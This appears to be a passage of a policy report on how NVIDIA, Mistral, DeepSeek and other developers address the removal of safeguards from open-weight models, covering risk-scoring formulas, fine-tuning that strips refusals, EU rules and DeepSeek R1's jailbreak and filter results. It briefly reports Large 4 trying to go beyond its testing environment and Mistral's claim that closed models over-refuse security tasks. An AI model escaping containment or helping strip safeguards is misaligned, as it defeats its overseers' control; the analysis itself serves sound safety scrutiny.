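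The available controls depend on how NVIDIA delivers the product. If it offers a model through a web API, it can record use, limit the number of requests and restrict inputs and outputs. If it publishes a general-purpose model as a file, it can apply controls only to the model and its training data. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that NVIDIA has "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" when a model is available for download. They add that the remaining risk is not always higher for a model than for a complete system. That is fair for a product range that includes image classifiers, but less reassuring for a large language model.

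To score a hazard, NVIDIA uses this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Part of the formula | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
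| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. NVIDIA calls the sum of duration and speed of onset "severity", but neither measures how many people a hazard would harm. A false news story and an engineered disease could get the same score if they were equally likely, lasting, sudden and hard to spot.

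The formula also has no term for how easily someone could remove the controls. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact score of an individual risk "does not provide much insight" and that NVIDIA mainly uses the scores to compare models and types of risk. But even these comparisons can mislead when NVIDIA offers the same model both through an API and as a download.

### A disinformation hazard with and without its controls

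The framework includes a template for recording an assessment. The template's example is a model that writes disinformation in response to adversarial prompts, which are worded to get around its safeguards. The hazard starts at 49, and the risk falls to 5 after NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds an implicit watermark, a hidden pattern in the output that software can detect.

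The template gives only these totals, and the published scale cannot produce a score of 49 because the possible scores jump from 48 to 64. The mismatch is probably a slip or a leftover from an earlier version of the scale. It makes little practical difference, but it means readers cannot reconstruct NVIDIA's example.

This illustrative calculation uses the published scale but is not NVIDIA's own. Suppose the disinformation hazard has a high probability (4), is permanent (2) and instantaneous (2), is latent and so very hard to detect (2), and occurs uniformly (1). Its score is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48. Blocking prompts lowers the frequency score from 4 to 1, rate limiting lowers the speed of onset score from 2 to 0.5, and the watermark lowers the detectability score from 2 to 1. The hazard's score falls to 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5, the same as in NVIDIA's template.

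| Controls still in place | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) | 5 |
| Prompt blocking and rate limiting | 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 1) | 7.5 |
| Prompt blocking and watermark | 1 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 1) | 8 |
| Rate limiting and watermark | 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) | 20 |
| None | 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) | 48 |

Prompt blocking lowers the score more than the other two controls do. Removing it quadruples the score, whereas removing either of the others raises it by 50 or 60 percent.

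If a user removes all three controls, the score returns to 48. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to remove anything, because none of the controls is part of the model. NVIDIA's template records that they act on the input data, the surrounding system and the output data. The user runs that system, so prompt blocking, rate limiting and a watermark that software adds during text generation exist only if the user installs them.

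For the downloadable version of such a model, a residual risk of 5 would be almost ten times too low. Without changing the formula, NVIDIA could correct this by scoring the downloadable version separately and leaving out every control that a user can remove. Nothing in the framework rules this out. Simkin and colleagues write that teams must consider mitigation carefully "based on the deployment strategy", which could be read as requiring this. But they give no separate method for open weights, and their only worked template relies entirely on controls that a downloader doesn't receive.

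A few of the framework's controls would still have an effect after someone downloads a model. NVIDIA filters its training data to exclude examples that could make misuse more likely. The framework gives known images of child sexual abuse as an example and does not mention filtering out dangerous biology or chemistry. It also lists WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, among the tests available for measuring frontier risks. The results of such a test would still be relevant to a modified model, since removing refusals leaves the knowledge in place.

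Most of NVIDIA's other tests attack the model as released. Expert red teams try to make the model produce harmful outputs, and before release NVIDIA runs garak, a public tool that applies known techniques for exploiting language models. These tests can find refusals that are easy to get around. The framework does not require anyone to fine-tune the refusals away and then measure what the model can do.

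### What the promise on fine-tuning covers

NVIDIA's risk framework addresses fine-tuning by users in only one sentence, which says the company will have measures to "restrict at-will fine tuning of frontier AI models without safeguards in NeMo customizer". NeMo Customizer is NVIDIA's software for adapting language models to particular uses. The measures are meant to give users fewer ways to retrain a model on data about dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often.

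NVIDIA names both of the main dangers, adding a harmful skill and removing refusals, while many developers mention neither in their documents. But NVIDIA does not describe the measures or say who would decide that a customer's data was too dangerous.

Where fine-tuning happens determines what such measures can achieve. On a hosted service, the developer sees the training data and keeps its filters on. It can also test whether the new version still refuses dangerous requests, and close the account of anyone it catches trying to remove the model's safeguards.

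Users who download a model's weights can fine-tune it on their own hardware, where they choose the examples, run the training and decide whether to test the result. They can avoid the restrictions in NeMo Customizer by using other training software. A restriction in one tool might stop a customer who prefers that tool and has no strong reason to switch, but it would hardly slow down a determined attacker.

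Even within NeMo Customizer, the restriction may be hard to enforce. NVIDIA describes the tool as a microservice, a self-contained program that runs alongside others. If a customer runs it on their own servers, NVIDIA may never see the training data, so it would have to build the restriction into the software and hope that nobody altered it.

The promised restriction in NeMo Customizer makes more sense alongside the sentence before it, which says that when a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, NVIDIA will "initially" limit access to the weights to essential staff. If the weights are private and customers can fine-tune the model only through NVIDIA's tool, the model would be fairly well protected, and the restriction would be one of the main protections. However, NVIDIA sets no condition for ending this initial period, and the restriction loses most of its value once NVIDIA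 publishes the weights.

NVIDIA also publishes much of what a person would need to train the model differently. In its model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest Nemotron model, NVIDIA (2026) links to the full training recipe, major portions of the training data and the software for reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. The company also offers the base version of the model, which has not gone through this later training, so, as with Gemma, someone who starts from it has no trained refusals to remove.

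According to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, NVIDIA's reinforcement learning included safety tasks. A well-funded group could in principle start from the base version and repeat much of the published training without the safety tasks. This would be far more expensive than stripping refusals from the finished model, so few attackers would do it. Openness on this scale also helps safety research, because outsiders can examine the training data and test whether filtering it differently would make a model harder to misuse.

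Nemotron 3 Ultra's size is a more practical obstacle. It has 550 billion parameters, and the uncompressed version needs at least eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips or sixteen H100s to run. Fine-tuning usually takes more memory than running a model, so Ultra is out of reach for most hobbyists, but not for a group that can rent servers. NVIDIA also publishes smaller Nemotron models, including one with 120 billion parameters that Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* describes as a recent addition.

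### Rollback and withdrawal after release

NVIDIA says it can respond to misuse of a released model by reducing access, returning to an earlier version or no longer offering the model. As a last resort, it can consider "full market removal or deletion of the model and its components". These measures work well for a model on NVIDIA's own servers, where the company can replace a faulty version for every user at once. If users have downloaded the weights, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss, withdrawing the model prevents new downloads but leaves existing copies working.

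NVIDIA lists rollback among the measures that reduce a hazard's duration. In the illustration above, if rollback made the hosted model's hazard transient, duration would fall from 2 to 0.5 and the score from 5 to 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 2. The hazard from the downloaded model without controls would still be permanent, so its score would stay at 48. If assessors assumed that withdrawing this model would also lower duration to 0.5, they would record 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 30, even though the actual hazard would be unchanged.

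The decision to withdraw a model also depends on detecting misuse. NVIDIA can monitor requests to its own API for misuse, but it can't see how people use copies they run themselves. It might learn of misuse there only from the police, a researcher or a news report, months after the model's release.

Withdrawing a model still has some value because it makes the model harder to find and signals to companies that they should stop using it. NVIDIA also promises to warn other developers of severe hazards through its security bulletins, which can reach people who already have the weights. These steps help users who want to be safe, such as a firm that has unknowingly built a product on a faulty model, but they don't stop someone who downloaded the model to misuse it.

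The framework's most useful measure against that user is staged access before release. NVIDIA says it can first offer a model to a limited audience and widen access as it learns more about the risks. For an open model, this could mean running it as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights. But NVIDIA presents this as an option, not a condition of open release.

### Whether Nemotron 3 Ultra is a frontier model

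In the abstract of the August 2025 framework, Simkin and colleagues state that "frontier AI models are not currently under development at NVIDIA". According to the Nemotron 3 Ultra model card, NVIDIA developed that model between December 2025 and April 2026 and released it on June 4. On the card, NVIDIA calls it a "frontier-scale" model and recommends it for "frontier reasoning".

The statement is still true by the framework's definition. NVIDIA defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". This excludes models that only match the most advanced ones, which the definition in the Seoul commitments covers.

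In the card for the uncompressed version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA (2026) compares it with six open-weight models, all from Chinese developers. Nemotron leads on only a few measures, including one for avoiding made-up answers. It scores 70.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while the others score between 73.5% and 76.2%. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it scores 26.7% without tools, compared with 37.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it as the most intelligent open-weight model from an American developer.

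The definition is the weaker part of NVIDIA's position. Like Google's, it compares a model with other models instead of setting a fixed level of danger. Nemotron could therefore improve every year and still not be covered by the promises about frontier models, as long as better models exist.

The preliminary assessment suggests the opposite. Simkin and colleagues equate MR5 with frontier models and base it on a wide variety of undefined capabilities or high levels of autonomy. NVIDIA describes Nemotron 3 Ultra as a "general purpose reasoning and chat model" and promotes it for AI agents. That arguably fits MR5, although an assessor could choose MR4 by treating the capabilities as distinct. At MR5, Ultra would have needed approval from an independent committee. It would also be a frontier model by one of NVIDIA's tests but not the other, and the framework does not make clear whether the promises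 on restricted weights and fine-tuning would then apply.

NVIDIA says in the cards for both versions that developers who build "foundation and fine-tuned models" into AI systems need to do additional testing with data specific to their use. It recommends the V-model, an engineering method that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing, and follows the same method in its own framework.

This makes the people who use the model responsible for testing it, which is the third of the five levels of response. The advice is sound, and a firm that follows it will probably find many ordinary faults. But fine-tuning that looks harmless sometimes accidentally removes a model's refusals, and tests with a firm's own data can miss this. Advice to repeat the safety tests after every change would therefore be more useful.

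NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software lets these developers check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. NVIDIA also offers separate safety models on its Nemotron page. Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents* describes the newest, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, as an open model with 4 billion parameters that sorts content into 23 safety categories. A company can run it alongside a fine-tuned Nemotron and, as long as the filter stays on, recover some of the protection that fine-tuning removed.

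### The purchase of Hugging Face

NVIDIA may soon own Hugging Face, the main platform where people share modified models. On September 3, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy the company for about $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the platform, which hosts more than 3 million models. NVIDIA says it is the largest contributor, with over 500 models.

NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by mid-November, and NVIDIA expects it to close in the first half of 2027. NDTV carried a Reuters report, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, that the US Department of Justice was asking how the deal would affect competition, including whether it would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Stan (2026) covered the inquiry on October 28 in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters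 reports*.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive and a prominent advocate of open models, resigned on November 12, which has added some uncertainty. NVIDIA named Colette Kress interim chief executive in its November 17 results. Mint reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, promised to keep fighting for open-source AI. Infobae's *La salida de Jensen Huang de Nvidia pone en duda el apoyo* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that a person at NVIDIA did not expect the change to affect Nemotron's development. NVIDIA had not said whether its plans for Hugging Face would change.

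NVIDIA's September announcement included no rule on hosting models with their safeguards removed. NVIDIA promised that Hugging Face would continue to support open models "from every model builder", and said developers everywhere can use and modify NVIDIA's own models. Taken literally, the promise includes people who publish versions that no longer refuse dangerous requests. NVIDIA also said it could help improve safety and model evaluation on the platform, which might lead to checks on uploaded models, but it gave no details.

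NVIDIA can currently withdraw a Nemotron model from its own page, but its framework gives it no control over the modified versions that other people upload. Owning Hugging Face would let it remove those versions or require uploaders to report whether their versions still refuse dangerous requests. It could do the same for modified versions of Gemma, Qwen or any other model on the platform.

NVIDIA may not go far in removing models stripped of their safeguards, because a company that promises an open platform to every developer has a commercial interest in removing as little as possible. Competition officials might also object if NVIDIA took down models built on a rival's work, even for safety reasons. A clear rule that applied equally to NVIDIA's own Nemotron models would answer part of that objection. Removal would make stripped models harder to find, but people could still share copies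 directly or host them elsewhere.

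## Mistral, the EU Code of Practice and responsibility passed to deployers

Mistral, like NVIDIA, shares its open models through Hugging Face and says very little about how retraining by others affects their safeguards. It leaves safety after download mostly to deployers, the people and organisations that put a model to use. Mistral has also signed the EU Code of Practice, which requires developers of the most powerful models to consider hostile fine-tuning before release. If any of its open models fall under the code, Mistral should have tested them for this, but it may not have had to tell the public.

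### Mistral's model cards

Mistral released Medium 3.5, a model with 128 billion parameters, in April 2026. *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, includes a purported quotation from the model card that deployers "bear primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls". Mistral probably never wrote this sentence. It is in neither the card that Mistral posted on Hugging Face nor the shorter one in its documentation (Mistral, 2026). ConductAtlas notes on the same page that it paraphrased the card and inferred the division of responsibility from what such cards usually contain. The documentation text that ConductAtlas (2026) captured at the time covers only the model's purpose, licence, prices and features.

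In the Hugging Face card, Mistral mostly recommends settings, reports benchmark scores and points users to software for fine-tuning the model. The licence restricts companies with large revenue, and Mistral tells users in the card not to violate other people's rights, including intellectual property. Neither limit concerns safety. The card includes no safety test results and no warning that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so it rates as "silence" on the five-level scale.

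Hugging Face already listed 13 fine-tuned versions of Medium 3.5, one merge and 34 compressed versions, and counted about 91,000 downloads of the original in a month. These numbers don't show how many of the modified versions refuse fewer requests than the original.

The closest match to the disputed sentence comes from NVIDIA. Its page *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b*, for people who run the model with NVIDIA's software, tells developers to do additional testing with data specific to their use. NVIDIA gives the same advice on the cards for its own Nemotron models, so the advice is poor evidence of what Mistral thinks.

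Mistral released Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, in December 2025. On the model card, Mistral recommends one of the model's number formats for fine-tuning because it can be more precise. At the launch, Mistral also offered to fine-tune its models for customers, advertising the service as a way to improve performance on their own tasks.

Mistral deprecated both models on October 31, 2026, and now directs new customers to Mistral Large 4. This affects what people build on Mistral's own service but not copies they have already downloaded.

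### Large 4 and its built-in refusals

Mistral previewed Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and published the weights on October 29. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a compressed version that runs on four of NVIDIA's B200 or B300 chips. Few individuals own such hardware, but companies and well-funded criminals can rent it.

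Mistral gives more safety information about Large 4 than about Medium 3.5. In its announcement of the open weights, Mistral says that the model's "built-in guardrails" distinguish defensive from malicious hacking, and that the model refuses an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public test sets. By Mistral's measurements, Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Google's largest Gemma 4 84% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%.

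The downloaded model includes these refusals, but the 96.6% figure applies only to the model as Mistral released it. Fine-tuning could bring that figure close to zero while leaving most of the model's hacking skill intact. In Mistral's announcement, Large 4 scores 79% on CyberGym-E2E, a test of finding, reproducing and patching real flaws in open-source software, and 51% on a broader cyber index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

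Mistral regards some refusals as a problem in themselves. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* (the model's nickname) reports Mistral's claim that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. Mistral argues that defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, which the safety filters on closed models can block. This is a fair point, and security firms do need such help. But such proof is often a working attack, so a model that is good at producing it is also useful to attackers if nothing makes it refuse.

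Before publishing the weights, Mistral planned a test similar to assessing a modified model. According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, the company said it would give cybersecurity experts and government authorities a version with fewer safety restrictions. If Mistral removed enough restrictions, this version could stand in for one whose refusals an attacker has removed. ITPro reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete, which suggests the results could have affected the release.

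Mistral does not appear to have published what the testers found, or said what result would have made it withhold the weights. It also kept training the model between the preview and the release. Stanciuc reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score on a test of command-line coding from 28% to 41%. If the testers received an early version, they examined a weaker model than the one people can now download. The plan is still more encouraging than anything on the Medium 3.5 card, but without results it does not put Large 4 at the fourth level of response.

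Mistral has addressed one part of what happens after download by telling teams that host Large 4 themselves to replace the protections on its API with their own. This makes those teams responsible for filters, a version of the third level. The instruction doesn't cover the model's own refusals or how fine-tuning affects them.

The company's leaders have been fairly relaxed about the risks in public. According to Cybernews, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment, but that Mistral had expected this and prevented it. A deployer would have to build its own containment. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, dismissed as self-serving American executives' warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He may be right about their motives, but a model stripped of its safeguards could help with a serious cyberattack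 even if it posed no existential threat.

### What the EU code requires

Mistral's obligations in Europe go well beyond what it says on its model cards. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models have these duties even if they publish the weights.

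The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to developers of systemic-risk models, who must identify, assess, mitigate and report risks throughout a model's life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission lists Mistral as a signatory of the whole code, whereas xAI signed only the safety chapter.

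A signatory with a systemic-risk model must write a safety framework that sets out how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept. It must examine at least four dangers: offensive hacking, loss of human control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error, and sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules.

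The chapter's evaluation rules require evaluators to put at least as much effort into elicitation as realistic misusers could, and they list fine-tuning as one of the techniques. A realistic misuser may be limited to clever prompts with a hosted model but can train the refusals out of an open one, so a developer that tested only the refusing version of an open model would fall short of this requirement.

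The rules on safeguards are even more demanding. Signatories must make their safeguards robust enough under adversarial pressure, explicitly including fine-tuning attacks, and must take into account how they distribute the model. Tamper-resistant safeguards have fared poorly when outsiders attacked them, so no known method of training refusals into open weights would meet a strict version of this standard.

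A developer could still justify publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model by showing that the model's risk would be acceptable even if someone removed its refusals. Filtering dangerous science out of the training data could make this easier to show. If the model without refusals were too dangerous, the developer would have to keep the weights private or find a safeguard that nobody has yet demonstrated.

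A company that followed the chapter for an open model would reach at least the fourth level of response. The chapter is much clearer about fine-tuning than Google's and NVIDIA's frameworks. Mistral's signature shows only what the company has promised, and outsiders would need its test results to know whether it has kept those promises.

### Which models count, and what Mistral must publish

Neither Mistral nor the Commission appears to have said publicly which of Mistral's models count as systemic-risk models. Knowing the training compute would largely settle this, but Mistral tends not to disclose it. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company zero for disclosing the compute behind the earlier Medium 3 and zero for disclosing the amount of training data.

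A rough calculation shows how much data each open model would need to cross the threshold. A common estimate for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model produces an output, and about four more when the training software works out how to change the weights.

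| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Medium 3.5 | 128 billion (all of them) | About 13 trillion |
| Large 3 | 41 billion | About 41 trillion |
| Large 4 | 52 billion | About 32 trillion |

Medium 3.5 is the smallest of the three but would cross the threshold with the least data, because it uses every parameter for every token. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. With that much data, Medium 3.5 and Large 4 would be over the threshold and Large 3 slightly under. Large 4's long reinforcement learning run would add to its training compute.

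So Medium 3.5 and Large 4 are plausibly systemic-risk models, but the calculation can't establish that they are. Mistral may have used less data than the calculation assumes. A developer can also argue that a model over the threshold lacks the capabilities that would make it a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model.

It is also unclear whether Mistral has a safety framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which gave the company a failing grade, was still urging it to publish a full one, and Mistral does not appear to have done so since. It could have a framework without publishing it. Under the code, a signatory must give the AI Office its complete framework, but it has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can also leave out details that would weaken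 its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

The code does not require even the summary if all of a signatory's models are at least as safe as a reference model that has already passed the full assessment or was on the market before the code. Mistral could therefore have a complete framework, with results from fine-tuned versions of its models, that only the AI Office has seen. It could also have concluded that none of its models are covered, in which case it might have no framework.

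Confidential compliance would have some value, because regulators could challenge a weak assessment before anyone was harmed. But it would not help deployers find out how easily Large 4's refusals can be removed. It also would not fulfil Mistral's Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, which was due before the EU code existed.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, the company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market is its provider and has a provider's duties. Someone who modifies the model can also become a provider. The European Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that this generally happens when the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

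Modifiers often can't know the original model's training compute, and usually won't know it for Mistral's models. In that case the Commission substitutes a threshold of one third of 10^25 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model, and one third of 10^23 if it is another general-purpose model.

Suppose that Large 4 is a systemic-risk model and that someone fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens. That is a generous amount for removing refusals, equivalent to 20,000 training examples of 500 tokens each. With 52 billion active parameters, the training takes

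6 × (52 × 10^9) × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^18 operations.

Mistral's figure of 49 billion active parameters for the preview gives the same rounded result. One third of 10^25 is about 3.3 × 10^24, so the modification is about a million times too small to make the person a provider.

| Tokens used for fine-tuning Large 4 | Operations | Share of the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.1 × 10^18 | About one millionth |
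| 1 billion | 3.1 × 10^20 | About one ten-thousandth |
| 100 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 1% |
| 10.7 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | All of it |

The same fine-tuning would use about one ten-thousandth of the compute needed to meet even the lower threshold for other general-purpose models. Merging uses almost no compute, and running the model without a filter uses none for modification.

The rule makes sense for the cases the Commission probably had in mind. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records should not have to document the model as though the hospital had built it from scratch, and almost nobody would customise open models if this were required. Anyone who modifies a model using a third of its original training compute has in effect trained a new one, about which the first developer knows little.

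But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the danger. Training a model on billions of tokens of Finnish literature takes far more compute than removing its refusals, yet makes it no better at helping with an attack. The rule will almost never make someone who removes refusals a provider, so the EU's duties on model providers can address safeguard removal only through the original developer. The safety chapter's requirements on fine-tuning therefore matter a great deal for open models.

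The one-third rule only determines who has the duties of a model provider, such as assessing systemic risks before release. People who modify models still have other legal duties. A company that builds a fine-tuned model into a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must follow the Act's separate rules for those systems once the rules take effect. Criminal law also applies to anyone who uses a model in an attack.

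### The case for making deployers responsible

Deployers know things about how they use a model that Mistral cannot know. A firm that tests its clients' networks may need a model that writes working attacks, while a school needs one that won't, so no single set of refusals suits both. The deployer can choose filters for its users, keep records of their requests, and step in when something goes wrong.

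Self-hosting is also a major reason customers choose open weights. A ministry or a bank may want to be sure that no outside company can read its requests. If Mistral monitored every copy for misuse, customers would lose that privacy. ITPro reports that Mistral presents the control that comes with self-hosting as an advantage for security teams, who can follow their own policies and avoid an AI provider's limits.

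These are good reasons to let deployers choose the controls for their own products, but weaker reasons to leave the testing of modified models to them. A firm that accidentally weakens Medium 3.5's refusals by fine-tuning has no published refusal rate from Mistral to compare with its own results. For Large 4, Mistral has published a figure for cyber requests. Measuring how refusals change under ordinary fine-tuning is expensive, but Mistral could do it once and thousands of deployers could use the results.

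A deployer may also remove safeguards on purpose, which is sometimes justified. For example, a security company might train the refusals out of Large 4 so that it can attack a client's systems with the client's permission. Its contract limits what it may attack, its client can sue it, and it has a reputation to lose. Mistral would be right to leave the decision to this company, which understands the job better and would be held responsible for any damage.

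A criminal group that downloads the same weights and does the same training also knows its own purpose better than Mistral does, but in this case that knowledge doesn't protect anyone. The group will ignore advice to add filters, and it has no reputation or contract at stake. The threat of prosecution may deter some members, but often the police won't know who they are. Making the deployer responsible gives the group's victims someone to blame but does very little to prevent the attack.

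Mistral does prohibit some of this behaviour. Its usage policy forbids customers to create malware or circumvent "AI safety filters" when using its products, according to ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and Circumvention Prohibition*. ConductAtlas has since withdrawn some of the clauses it had quoted from this policy, so its quotations may be unreliable. But Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms* also ban bypassing security or moderation mechanisms.

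These rules work best on services where Mistral can see what customers do. Mistral's *Additional Terms* allow it to monitor use of its products by automated means, and its usage policy allows it to suspend or close accounts. It is unclear whether fine-tuning downloaded weights to remove refusals would count as circumventing a filter in a Mistral product. Even if it did, Mistral could not see it happening and would have no account to close.

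Against a deliberate attacker, the most important decisions are those that Mistral makes before release and that deployers cannot make for it: what it trains the model on, how it tests a version without refusals, and whether it publishes the weights.

Mistral could reply that withholding Large 4 would achieve little, because attackers can use other open models. Its own figures give this some support. On the Artificial Analysis cyber index, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56%, compared with 51% for Large 4. The reply is less convincing for the coding work that also goes into an attack, since Mistral advertises Large 4 as the best open-weight model for coding. Its release adds more to what attackers can do if it is well ahead of the other open models.

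## What DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu say and leave unsaid

Mistral could cite several open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as alternatives to its own. DeepSeek conceded in a 2025 paper that fine-tuning can undo a public model's protections, but it reported no tests of a fine-tuned version. Its report on the newer V4 models has no section on safety. Alibaba and Zhipu appear to have published even less on the subject. China's regulation of AI services inside the country may partly explain why the companies have published so little, but those rules do little about weights that people download abroad.

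### Three kinds of silence

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu may run tests and have internal rules, but outsiders can't hold them to those rules without a published safety framework. This is most awkward for Zhipu, which promised a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments.

When a company's model report doesn't mention modification, readers can't tell whether the developer tested a retrained version and kept the results private, or never considered the problem.

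A report that mentions the risk but doesn't test for it shows that the developer was aware of it, which makes the missing test harder to excuse. The mention is still more useful than silence to people who build on the model, because it warns them that their own fine-tuning could weaken its refusals.

| Developer | Safety framework | Model documentation that omits modification | Documentation that mentions it |
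|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None published | V4 report | R1 paper, which concedes the risk but tests no retrained version |
| Alibaba | None published | Qwen3 report | None apparent |
| Zhipu | None published, despite its Seoul promise | No safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2 | None apparent |

Public risk assessments seem to be rare among Chinese releases. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language article on Chinese developers, reports that only nine of 857 releases, or about 1%, had one before launch. A count that large probably includes many small or specialised models that hardly need an assessment, so the share may be higher among flagship models.

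### DeepSeek's concession in the R1 paper

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1* that users can trick the model into writing plans for making explosives, and that its stronger reasoning makes such plans more workable. They add that a public model is "vulnerable to further fine-tuning that could compromise inherent safety protections". The version published in *Nature* in 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, contains the same sentence.

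The paper also has a long safety report, with far more figures than Google gave for Gemma 4. Most of it compares R1 alone with R1 behind DeepSeek's "risk control system", the filter on its own service. The filter checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, with a prompt that sets out eleven safety standards. V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them, and the system can retract an answer that does.

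Guo and colleagues wrote 20 test questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. In a separate test, the team combined the questions with jailbreaks drawn from a collection of 2,232 templates. They also translated the questions into 50 languages.

| Test of R1 | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
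| Unsafe answers to direct questions | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Unsafe answers to questions with a jailbreak | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Safety score across 50 languages (higher is safer) | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| Score on HarmBench, a public safety test (higher is safer) | 35.0% | 89.3% |

When jailbroken, R1 gave unsafe answers about 20 times as often without the filter as with it. The filter worked mostly by blocking questions, since the filtered service rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak questions. The HarmBench gap is less alarming than it looks because R1 did badly on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

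DeepSeek's report is valuable for open weights because the middle column of the table describes the copy that people download. It measures one form of safeguard removal, running the model without its filters.

DeepSeek did not test the other form, in which someone retrains the model to stop refusing. Retraining might not have changed R1's refusal figures much, because a jailbreak already got an unsafe answer to most questions. More importantly, DeepSeek did not measure how much those answers would help someone cause harm. GPT-4o judged whether an answer met ethical and safety standards, and a vague paragraph about a weapon could fail that test as easily as a working recipe. A capability evaluation of a version without refusals would have shown how dangerous R1 was when used by someone who knew what to ask.

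Guo and colleagues observe that locally deployed open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because they lack a risk control system, and they recommend that developers who offer R1 as a service build a similar one. They print the full review prompt, which deployers can copy, adapting its standards. This approach makes deployers responsible for filters, much as Mistral does for Large 4, and puts R1 at a version of the third level of response. Their advice doesn't include repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning.

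The safety report may also have come too late to influence the release. DeepSeek took some of its benchmark results from a public leaderboard in April 2025, about three months after publishing the weights. It may have done other tests earlier.

DeepSeek has itself done downstream modification. To spread R1's reasoning skill, it fine-tuned six smaller models from other companies on about 800,000 examples and released the results. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family. One of the Llama models, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, had already been through Meta's training as an assistant, so fine-tuning could have weakened its refusals. DeepSeek evaluated the six on mathematics, science and coding but included none of them in its safety tables, although it warns about fine-tuning and was well placed to check the effects of its own.

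People who want a version with few refusals may not need to fine-tune R1, because DeepSeek also published R1-Zero, an experimental model whose reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers in the right format. For R1 itself, DeepSeek trained a separate safety scorer on 106,000 labelled examples, but used such scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

### What the V4 report leaves out

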